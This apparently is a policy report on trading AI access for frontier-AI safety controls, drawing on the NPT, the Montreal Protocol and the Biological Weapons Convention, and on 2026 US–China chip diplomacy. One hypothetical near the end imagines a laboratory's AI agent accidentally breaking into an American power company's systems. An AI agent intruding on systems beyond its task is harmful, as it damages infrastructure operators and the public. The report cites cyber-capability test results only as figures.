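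The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If closed models can find a certain kind of flaw today, a hospital may have about half a year to fix its systems before attackers can find the same flaws with a model that nobody monitors. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that this period is getting shorter. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but AISI, which has no products to sell, draws the same conclusion. A ministry with no cyber staff could let the whole six months pass without fixing its systems.

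### What users gain from openness

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, cyber tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A health ministry that could afford 1,000 such jobs with Claude could afford more than 44,000 with DeepSeek. But cheap models also lower the cost of repeated attacks. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

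Users can also adapt an open model to a local language or a particular job, and nobody can cut them off, as happened to Fable 5 users for almost three weeks. Gordon reports that Chinese models were popular in many developing countries, and that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many models, were all Chinese in one week of June. (OpenRouter serves mostly software developers, so its figures do not describe the whole market.)

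Users who do not depend on a model's developer still depend on chip suppliers. A Brazilian university can download K3 without permission, but it needs powerful hardware to run a model of that size well, and its supplier now needs an American licence to sell it covered GPUs. Chip controls therefore reduce the benefit developing countries get from open Chinese models. Criminals using the model need hardware too, although they can rent it or steal access.

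Published weights also let outsiders study how a model works, and AISI's researchers depend on them for some safety work. Some useful tests can be done without them, since the British and American testers assessed K3 before its weights were due to be published. Results can be delayed even when testers have access. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision at the Commerce Department held up the findings for months.

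Chinese officials have acknowledged that open models carry risks, but resolution 78/311 and China's 2025 action plan cover these risks only briefly. Neither text sets a level of danger at which a developer should keep a model's weights private.

Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried about a ban. A ban might keep the models out of American offices, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because copies would remain in other countries and criminals would ignore it.

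Delaying a release is a more promising compromise than banning it. Before releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, a developer could let outside testers examine it and give software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find. Clinics and schools would wait a few months for the newest version and could use the previous one in the meantime. AISI says no current method makes an open release safe, but combining several could reduce the risk. Delay would not help much against biological misuse, because a software update cannot protect people from a pathogen.

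### Uses that need no frontier system

Most of what developing countries want from AI does not require a frontier model. Software that screens eyes for diabetic damage, forecasts floods or translates farming advice does not need the ability to break into a network. Many of these systems are small enough to run on hardware that American chip controls do not cover. Larger jobs, such as summarising medical records or helping officials write code, may need a general-purpose model, but Gordon estimates that DeepSeek's V4 already performs about as well as the leading American models of early 2026. For these uses, a government can have wider access without giving up any control on frontier AI.

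The conflict arises where the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same. A cyber response team in Nairobi would benefit from the same abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. A vaccine laboratory in Dakar might want a model that can correct errors in difficult experiments, and so might someone trying to make a pathogen. Restricting these abilities will disadvantage some legitimate users, so it makes sense to check who the users are and what they need. A country that wants to train its own frontier model raises a similar problem, since it would need thousands of controlled chips and would add another developer for others to watch.

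Wider access can conflict with risk controls even when the intended use is harmless. A rural clinic that wants help with patient notes does not need a model that can plan a cyberattack, but the cheapest capable model it can download may be able to do both. Developers could avoid this by publishing smaller or more specialised models for common jobs and testing their largest ones more strictly before release. That would not always be practical, because one general model is easier to maintain than ten specialised ones.

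A model can also be dangerous without being at the frontier. In July 2026, K3 was well behind the leading American models but still completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Controls based on test performance could have covered K3 and any later, cheaper model with the same ability, while controls limited to the few most capable models would have missed it.

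## How earlier treaties exchanged access for restraint

When wider access and tighter control conflict, governments can sometimes agree to an exchange in which one side accepts a restriction and gets something it values in return. They have tried this in treaties on nuclear technology, ozone-destroying chemicals and biology, and proposals for an AI bargain often borrow from those treaties.

### Why governments link issues

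No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its promises. A government mostly keeps them because it wants the other side to go on cooperating, so a promise is fragile if breaking it would bring more than it cost. Issue linkage can change that sum. In this invented example, a government weighs whether to break a promise on inspections, a promise on trade, or both:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Cooperation lost afterwards | Does the promise hold? |
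|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | 10 | 6 | No |
| Trade alone | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 13 | 15 | Yes |

Linking the trade deal to inspections uses the deal's 6 spare units of deterrence to enforce the inspections. The economics paper *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating "slack enforcement power".

The figure of 15 is correct only if neither agreement affects the value of the other. If either one partly makes up for the lack of the other, the combined loss is greater than 15 and the link is stronger. But if each is worth little without the other, the combined loss might be only 11. The government would then break both promises, and the link would have destroyed a trade deal that worked on its own. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), which models trade and cross-border pollution, also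 shows that a rule forcing countries to settle several subjects together sometimes helps and sometimes has no effect.

In *Why Collaborate?*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1980) emphasized what governments know and believe. He distinguished tactical links between issues, which negotiators make only for leverage, from substantive ones, which rest on a shared belief that the issues belong together. A threat to stop buying a neighbour's wheat until it signs a fishing treaty is tactical. The link between reactors and inspections is substantive, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

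### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The treaty also obliges members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, so the non-nuclear states expected more than technology in return.

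A government declares to the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors check these records against their own measurements. They aim to detect promptly if enough material for a bomb has gone missing, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. This method is less effective against undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and outsiders discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA has since offered a stricter agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline it.

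IAEA members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, while most technical help comes from a voluntary fund. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how much help developing countries should receive, so they cannot show that they have received too little.

The longest dispute has been over supplier controls. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and on what terms. Since 1992 members have required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, and members are especially reluctant to sell enrichment technology.

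Iran and many non-aligned states see this as a breach of Article IV, because a self-selected group can refuse a buyer that has kept its promises. The suppliers answer that Article IV protects only peaceful uses and that the treaty forbids them to help anyone get a bomb. Their reading fits the text better, since "fullest possible" exchange doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. But their position became harder to defend in 2008, when they exempted India from the inspection rule and so gave a country outside the treaty better terms than some of its members had.

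Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA aid with making or reprocessing nuclear fuel.

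In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by contrast, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that a power programme adds technical skill but also attracts scrutiny and gives the government more to lose from sanctions.

Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change any of these results. Governments that already want weapons may also request civilian help as cover, which would make the aid seem to contribute more to weapons programs than it does. Still, the findings are more consistent than they first appear. Help with making or reprocessing nuclear fuel is risky, while a power station that depends on foreign fuel and regular inspection gives outsiders some influence over its owner.

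China tested its first bomb in 1964 and condemned the NPT as a superpower monopoly. In 1983 the US State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme. China joined the NPT in 1992 and, despite having criticised supplier clubs, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It has kept building reactors in Pakistan, which is outside the treaty, and says that agreements from before 2004 cover them. Other members of the group consider this a breach of its rules.

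Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. The treaty helped limit the spread, but so did American security guarantees, which gave countries such as Germany and Japan a reason not to build their own weapons. The treaty's members still link access to restraint. In a text from an earlier review conference, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they recognise that breaches of the treaty undermine peaceful uses as well as disarmament.

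They agree on far less beyond that. The 2026 review conference ended without a final document, as the previous two had. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that members argued over issues including the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) records that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, had written four drafts. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

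### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and poorer countries were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. China and India stayed out at first and said they wanted money and technology before joining.

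The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals a ten-year grace period. Rich countries had to end CFC production by 1996 and developing ones by 2010. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. They also amended Article 5 to state that these countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on the promised finance and technology. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

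The Fund pays only the agreed extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory in Ghana would spend $900,000 to replace its production line with one that used CFCs, and $1.2 million for one that did not, the Fund would pay the $300,000 difference. This limits what donors owe and lets them dispute a figure without renegotiating the whole agreement. Developed countries contribute according to a set scale. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee, and no decision can pass a vote without majorities of both developing and developed countries.

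Countries that stayed outside also risked losing suppliers and customers, because members could not trade the controlled chemicals with a non-member unless it showed that it was following the rules anyway. All UN member states have now joined. China's and India's demands suggest that the Fund mattered, but the trade limits applied in the same years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The sums have been modest. The budgets the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, or $173 million a year, and some of that is unspent money carried over from earlier periods. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, which averages about $425,000 a project.

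Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Many of these substances also trap heat, and IISD cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

China has been the Fund's largest recipient and its hardest test. In 2013 the Fund promised it up to $385 million to stop making hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, by 2030. IISD (2013) reported that this would prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at about five cents a tonne. The Fund was to pay in instalments, verifying progress before each new one and deducting any interest China had earned on the last (UN Environment Programme [UNEP], 2013). China's environment ministry says the country had phased out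 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by the end of 2024, half the total for all developing countries (Hou, 2025, *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances*).

Not everyone in China complied. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Official reports had missed the problem, but scientists could find it without permission to enter Chinese factories.

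The treaty's members have since extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier funding. The total is 57% of the lower estimate and 28% less than in the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. If it proves too small, developing countries can cite Article 5 when they miss a target.

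Checking compliance has also become harder. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, exceed what countries report. At the same November meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bars members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, or helping anyone else get them. Under Article X, members also agree to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development.

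The Biological Weapons Convention provides no way to check whether members keep their promises of restraint and access. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after it joined the convention, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. The promise of access is also hard to check because, as Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University point out, without a further agreement or an institution to support Article X, each member decides for itself what the article covers and whether it has complied.

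Members have argued about export controls for most of the treaty's life. In 1985 some mostly Western countries formed the Australia Group, whose members require export licences for pathogens and equipment on common lists. A large fermenter, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Exporters say they must be free to refuse a sale because the convention forbids them to help a weapons programme. Importers such as Iran and Cuba reply that a supplier can block a vaccine plant on suspicion alone, and that the buyer has nowhere to appeal.

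Verification might have eased this dispute, since a country that had passed inspection would have a better claim to buy. Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. Biology does make inspection difficult, because a small team can grow a dangerous culture in an ordinary laboratory and destroy it within hours.

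China, a member since 1984, has supported a binding verification agreement and sided with importers on trade. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on technology for peaceful uses. Most Western states voted against it. China's main contribution to restraint is the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese, American and international experts wrote together. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting a reference to the guidelines from a draft agreement. China had wanted members to "endorse" them and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

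That draft came out of four years of talks. It would create one body to organise cooperation under Article X and another to give scientific advice, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. Delegates arranged the paragraphs on the two bodies to mirror each other, which Guthrie takes as a sign that the bodies are politically connected. Under the draft, members would agree only to hold more discussions on verification, and the United States has questioned any mention of legally binding measures.

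Funding for the cooperation body is also uncertain. The original idea was to use members' compulsory dues, but India noted that negotiators had switched to voluntary contributions to seek consensus. The United States then objected to donors that are not member states, such as the EU. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. That figure overstates their progress, because the chair had set aside the most divisive subjects, including sanctions, and no part of the text is final until members accept the whole document. Delegates settled one paragraph on limits to transfers, but only by rewriting it to refer to what earlier conferences had said. The chair noted that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that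 biology was advancing faster than efforts to govern it.

The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that began the talks, said the process "risks imploding" if the session fails. Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance cooperation against science advice.

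Even so, Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. The ban may have worked because states shared a revulsion for the weapons and saw limited military use for them, with the promise of access contributing little.

### What separated success from failure

| Condition | NPT | Montreal Protocol | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap substitute | Partly: countries can import reactor fuel instead of making it | Yes, for most uses | No: vaccine makers need the same equipment as weapon makers |
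| A defined cost to cover | No | The agreed extra cost of compliance | No |
| Few suppliers who act together | Yes, with exceptions for India and Pakistan | Yes, through trade limits that all members apply | Only in part: many firms sell the equipment |
| Duties that others can check | Yes at declared sites, less so at secret ones | Mostly, through trade data and air samples | No |

Many uses of CFCs had no good substitute in 1987, and the Montreal Protocol helped create the substitutes that followed. Durwood Zaelke, who runs an institute that campaigns for fast climate action, says in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. Negotiators therefore don't need to wait for a substitute if industry could plausibly develop one. Fermenters don't meet that condition, because no schedule could have produced one that works only for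 vaccines.

Suppliers acting together help an exchange of access for restraint only if buyers accept their authority. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had half the votes on spending, and the trade limits applied to any country that had not joined. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group excluded buyers from their decisions, so even reasonable refusals to supply looked like discrimination.

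Both the BWC talks and, in practice, the Montreal Protocol have run by consensus, so consensus does not explain the difference between the treaties. According to UNEP, a UN official warned in 2026 that a vote over one committee seat would be the Montreal Protocol's first failure to reach consensus in its 40-year history. However, the protocol allows a vote as a last resort, which makes it less rewarding to hold out.

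Three treaties are too few to prove that any of these conditions is essential. The Montreal Protocol may also have succeeded because it dealt with an easier problem, since no government thinks its survival depends on a refrigerant. Stronger evidence comes from comparing cases within that treaty, where the members and the Fund were the same. Compliance has been easiest to establish where outsiders could measure emissions and trace them to a source, and most disputed where they could not.

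The order of delivery mattered too. China had to show progress before it received each new payment from the Multilateral Fund, so donors could stop paying if it failed to meet its commitments. Nuclear knowledge cannot be taken back once a country has it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, trained its engineers, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

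## Whether access could be exchanged for frontier-AI controls

Governments could try to exchange access to AI for controls on frontier AI in at least three ways, each involving different parties and goods.

| Exchange | One side gives | The other side gives |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | Suppliers offer chips, models or aid | Developing countries accept safety duties |
| Chips for restraint | The United States eases its technology limits | China restrains its frontier developers |
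| Paragraph for paragraph | Governments that put risk first accept UN text on development | Governments that put development first accept UN text on risk |

### Proposals for conditional access

Most of the written proposals concern conditional access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a mild version as part of an international project for AI safety research. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but it could attract more members by licensing its other valuable inventions cheaply to member states.

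In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) asks more of the suppliers. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI as Eisenhower proposed using the American lead in nuclear technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining either effort. The plan therefore depends on the United States regulating its own developers, but the June 2026 executive order on frontier models ruled out licensing.

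*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a report by Claire Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what suppliers could share, mainly access to finished AI systems, a share of the money that AI earns, and resources such as computing power. A supplier can stop payments or close an account if the recipient breaks its promises, but it cannot easily recover chips. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, Dennis and colleagues also suggest that sharing could appeal to leading AI states that want a larger market share. That motive would also tempt suppliers to drop any condition that put customers off.

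The same review describes a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body would certify states that regulate AI properly. To be certified, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. The restriction resembles the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Kenya, for example, would need a certified frontier AI law before a university in Nairobi could buy such chips, even though no Kenyan company trains frontier models. The rule would put little pressure on the United States, which controls most exports of these chips.

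The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, is the closest any government has come to such a scheme. It divided the world into a small group of close allies with almost no restrictions, a group of arms-embargoed countries that already could not buy AI chips, and a large middle category (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some buyers in the middle category could get more chips by meeting security standards. These standards were meant to keep chips and model weights from leaking to places such as China, and did not require testing models for dangerous abilities.

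Turkel writes in *US AI leadership needs smarter controls* that critics, including the main American chip industry association, called the rule unrealistic and said it kept American companies out of important markets.

### When a country would accept conditions

A country will accept safety duties if the offer is still better than what it could get without them. Suppose that it values an offer of chips and models at 10, and that the duties would cost it 3 in staff, paperwork and lost freedom. The offer is then worth 7. All the numbers in this table are invented:

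| Situation | Value of access | Cost of duties | Net value | Best unconditional offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alternative | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Accept |
| Strong alternative | 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 | Refuse |
| Strong alternative, but the supplier pays for the testers | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Accept |

If a supplier's offer is worth 10 to a country and the alternative is worth 8, the country will accept only duties that cost it less than 2. A supplier that wants stricter duties has to improve its offer or pay part of the cost, as the Multilateral Fund does for factories that give up ozone-depleting chemicals.

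Developing countries already have a good alternative to American AI models in China's open-source ones. Sam Daws, an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that China's low-cost, open-source AI could serve as a base for farming or education software in developing countries. A government that can download such a model has little reason to sign a safety agreement to get a slightly better American one.

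Conditions on access are more likely to work for advanced chips, because few companies make them and they cannot be downloaded. They might also work for restricted models such as Mythos 5, which a national cyber response team may badly want and cannot replace with anything on the open market.

### Why each supplier would undercut the other

Conditional access would therefore last only if both American and Chinese suppliers imposed the duties. In a second invented example, sales and influence in developing countries are worth 6 in total. If both suppliers impose the duties, they split the 6 equally, and each also gains 2 from a lower risk of catastrophe. If only one imposes them, the other gets all 6 and neither gets the safety benefit.

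| | China imposes duties | China drops duties |
|---|---|---|
| **United States imposes duties** | United States 5, China 5 | United States 0, China 6 |
| **United States drops duties** | United States 6, China 0 | United States 3, China 3 |

The United States and China would both be better off if both imposed duties (a payoff of 5 each) than if both dropped them (3 each). But each gains by dropping its own duties, whatever the other does. Without an agreement that each can check, both will probably drop them.

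The result changes if the governments take the danger more seriously. If the safety benefit were worth 4 to each instead of 2, imposing duties together would give each 7, and neither would gain by defecting, which would yield only 6. Each would still need to believe that the other would keep its word, because a supplier that imposes duties alone gets nothing. The UN's scientific panel could help by giving both governments the same account of the risk.

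Neither Beijing nor Washington currently makes access conditional on safety. China's lack of conditions is part of its appeal to developing countries, and WAICO set no entry requirements. If Beijing began to demand model tests, it would lose some of its advantage over Washington. It would also have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of capable models, because it could not enforce conditions on weights that anyone can copy.

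The American government wants to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, so safety requirements would hinder its exports too. In its draft letter to partner countries, it has considered a loyalty condition that would bar them from working with China, which China could not join in imposing.

President Trump may also reduce what the United States has to offer. On 20 November 2026 he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, a country such as Brazil would lose one of its main ways of getting American computing power, and a Chinese offer with no conditions would look better.

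### Objections from developing countries

Making access to AI conditional on frontier controls conflicts with the idea of a right to development. If all peoples are entitled to take part in technological progress, a supplier that makes them earn access is treating a right as a favour. The suppliers also created most of the frontier risk, since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese.

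Suppliers can reply that the 1986 declaration is not legally binding and that resolution 78/311 leaves them free to set conditions, but this does not make the conditions fair. They would be easier to defend if the suppliers' own laboratories had to pass the same tests. Suppliers could also limit the conditions to the goods that create the danger, such as large chip clusters and models that can attack networks. Flood warnings and courses on buying software do not need to depend on a safety treaty.

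A more practical objection is that most developing countries have no frontier programme to restrain. A promise by Lesotho not to train a dangerous model, for example, would not change what Lesotho does or make anyone safer for now. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a 2025 ITU report that found that more than 150 countries had no AI computing hubs. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

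These figures suggest that duties on developing countries would address only a small part of the problem. Countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia, are exceptions. They could require operators to know who rents their machines, protect stored model weights from theft and report serious incidents. But when the operator is an American or Chinese company, its home government could often impose the same duties without a bargain over access.

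A promise to accept controls can be useful even if a state makes it before it has the technology. Most of the states that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no weapons programme when they joined, and the treaty made it harder for them to start one later. If training a dangerous model becomes much cheaper, governments that already have safety laws and trained inspectors will be better prepared. This is a good reason to help governments build such institutions now, though it does little to justify withholding technology until they do.

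### What China would want for restraint

China already supplies capacity building, so it would not restrain its laboratories in return for training courses or cloud credits. It would more likely want advanced chips or equal standing with the United States in setting the rules.

China's interest in chips was clear at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Biden administration sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The talks made little progress.

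Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should again reject any deal that trades chips for safety. He wants narrow talks on extreme risks instead, starting with how to test for them. Chinese researchers have become more capable partners for this. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described its results as similar to his company's.

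Singer's proposal rests on the view that China has its own reasons to prevent a catastrophe, so the United States need not offer it incentives. That is persuasive for measures that require little of China, such as comparing test methods, but less so for more demanding ones. A Chinese laboratory that delayed a popular model for six months would lose customers, and Beijing might well ask for something in return.

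American officials are unlikely to exchange chips for AI controls, because they regard their technological lead as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, selling China better chips would make the United States less safe even if China tested every model.

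The chips Washington is willing to sell give it little leverage in a negotiation. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it built its own. Three days earlier, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The United States would have to offer something better, but Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips".

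American chips will also lose value as a bargaining tool if Chinese manufacturers catch up. Trump said that if Americans did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own. Bessent thinks Chinese manufacturers are probably many years behind. If so, Washington has time to use chips in a bargain but less reason to hurry.

The US has eased its chip export controls before, but not in exchange for safety commitments. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That December, Trump approved H200 sales on condition that the US government receive a 25% share. The controls are therefore negotiable, but safety goals have had to compete with US interests in minerals and revenue.

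Equal standing might be easier to offer. Daws sees room for China in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies that developed from the group that excluded China at Seoul. Members could admit China in return for joint tests of Chinese and American models. They could also suspend China if it broke the rules, which makes membership safer to offer than a shipment of chips. Some might fear leaks, and Singer advises both sides not to share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

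### Whether either side could check the bargain

Some promises of restraint are much easier to check than others. These are examples of what China might promise:

| Promise | How outsiders could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights of dangerous models private | Watch for public releases | A single release is permanent |
| Test models before release | Repeat the tests on the released model | The laboratory may hide bad results from models it never releases |
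| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with evidence from victims and other countries | An accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside |
| Train no model above a set size | Inspect data centres and count chips | Governments are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors |

China would want to check American promises in the same way, and American laboratories would be no more eager to open their data centres.

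Even a promise that is easy to check can fail if the country making it has already received everything it was offered in return. Suppose the United States delivered 100,000 advanced chips at once in exchange for China's promise to test models before release for five years. If China stopped testing after six months, it would still have all the chips. If the United States instead delivered 10,000 chips every six months, China would have only 10,000 when it stopped testing, and the United States could withhold the rest.

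Smaller deliveries would limit the American loss but would not solve the problem for China, because a laboratory that had delayed a model for a year could not get that year back if Washington then stopped the deliveries. China would have good reason to worry about this, since American chip policy has changed several times since 2022.

Renting out computing power would be easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner can close the account. But the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November placed restrictions on renting to Chinese companies. A deal could exempt supervised rentals, though American officials would have to trust data centre operators to report what their customers were doing.

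Chips that their maker could switch off remotely would also reduce the risk of giving China access before it adopts the controls it agreed to. China would probably refuse such chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

Offering chips in exchange for controls has a further drawback. Advanced chips would help China train more capable models, so each delivery would increase the computing power that the promised controls were supposed to keep safe. The Multilateral Fund did not have this problem, because each payment reduced the danger by funding machinery that did not need the harmful chemicals.

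### What the 2026 talks produced

The US–China talks of autumn 2026 gave both governments a chance to link chips and safety. In September they held an AI dialogue, their first as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The same teams were discussing tariffs, so they could easily have combined the subjects.

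Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House said they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

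A channel for reporting AI incidents can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory accidentally broke into an American power company's systems, Beijing could tell Washington it was an accident before Washington treated it as an attack. Such a channel does not require either country to test a model or delay a release.

On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi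 Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The US official in charge of the AI dialogue helped to restrict China's access to computing power three days before the US president met Xi. This is strong evidence that Washington was not offering China chips in exchange for frontier-AI controls.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies, held its leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. Xi and other Asian leaders said AI must be fairly shared and regulated, while Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the leaders adopted a general statement and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation.

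In his separate meeting with Trump, Xi asked for closer communication to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He raised fair access with the whole group and safety with the United States, but the published accounts do not show him making one depend on the other.

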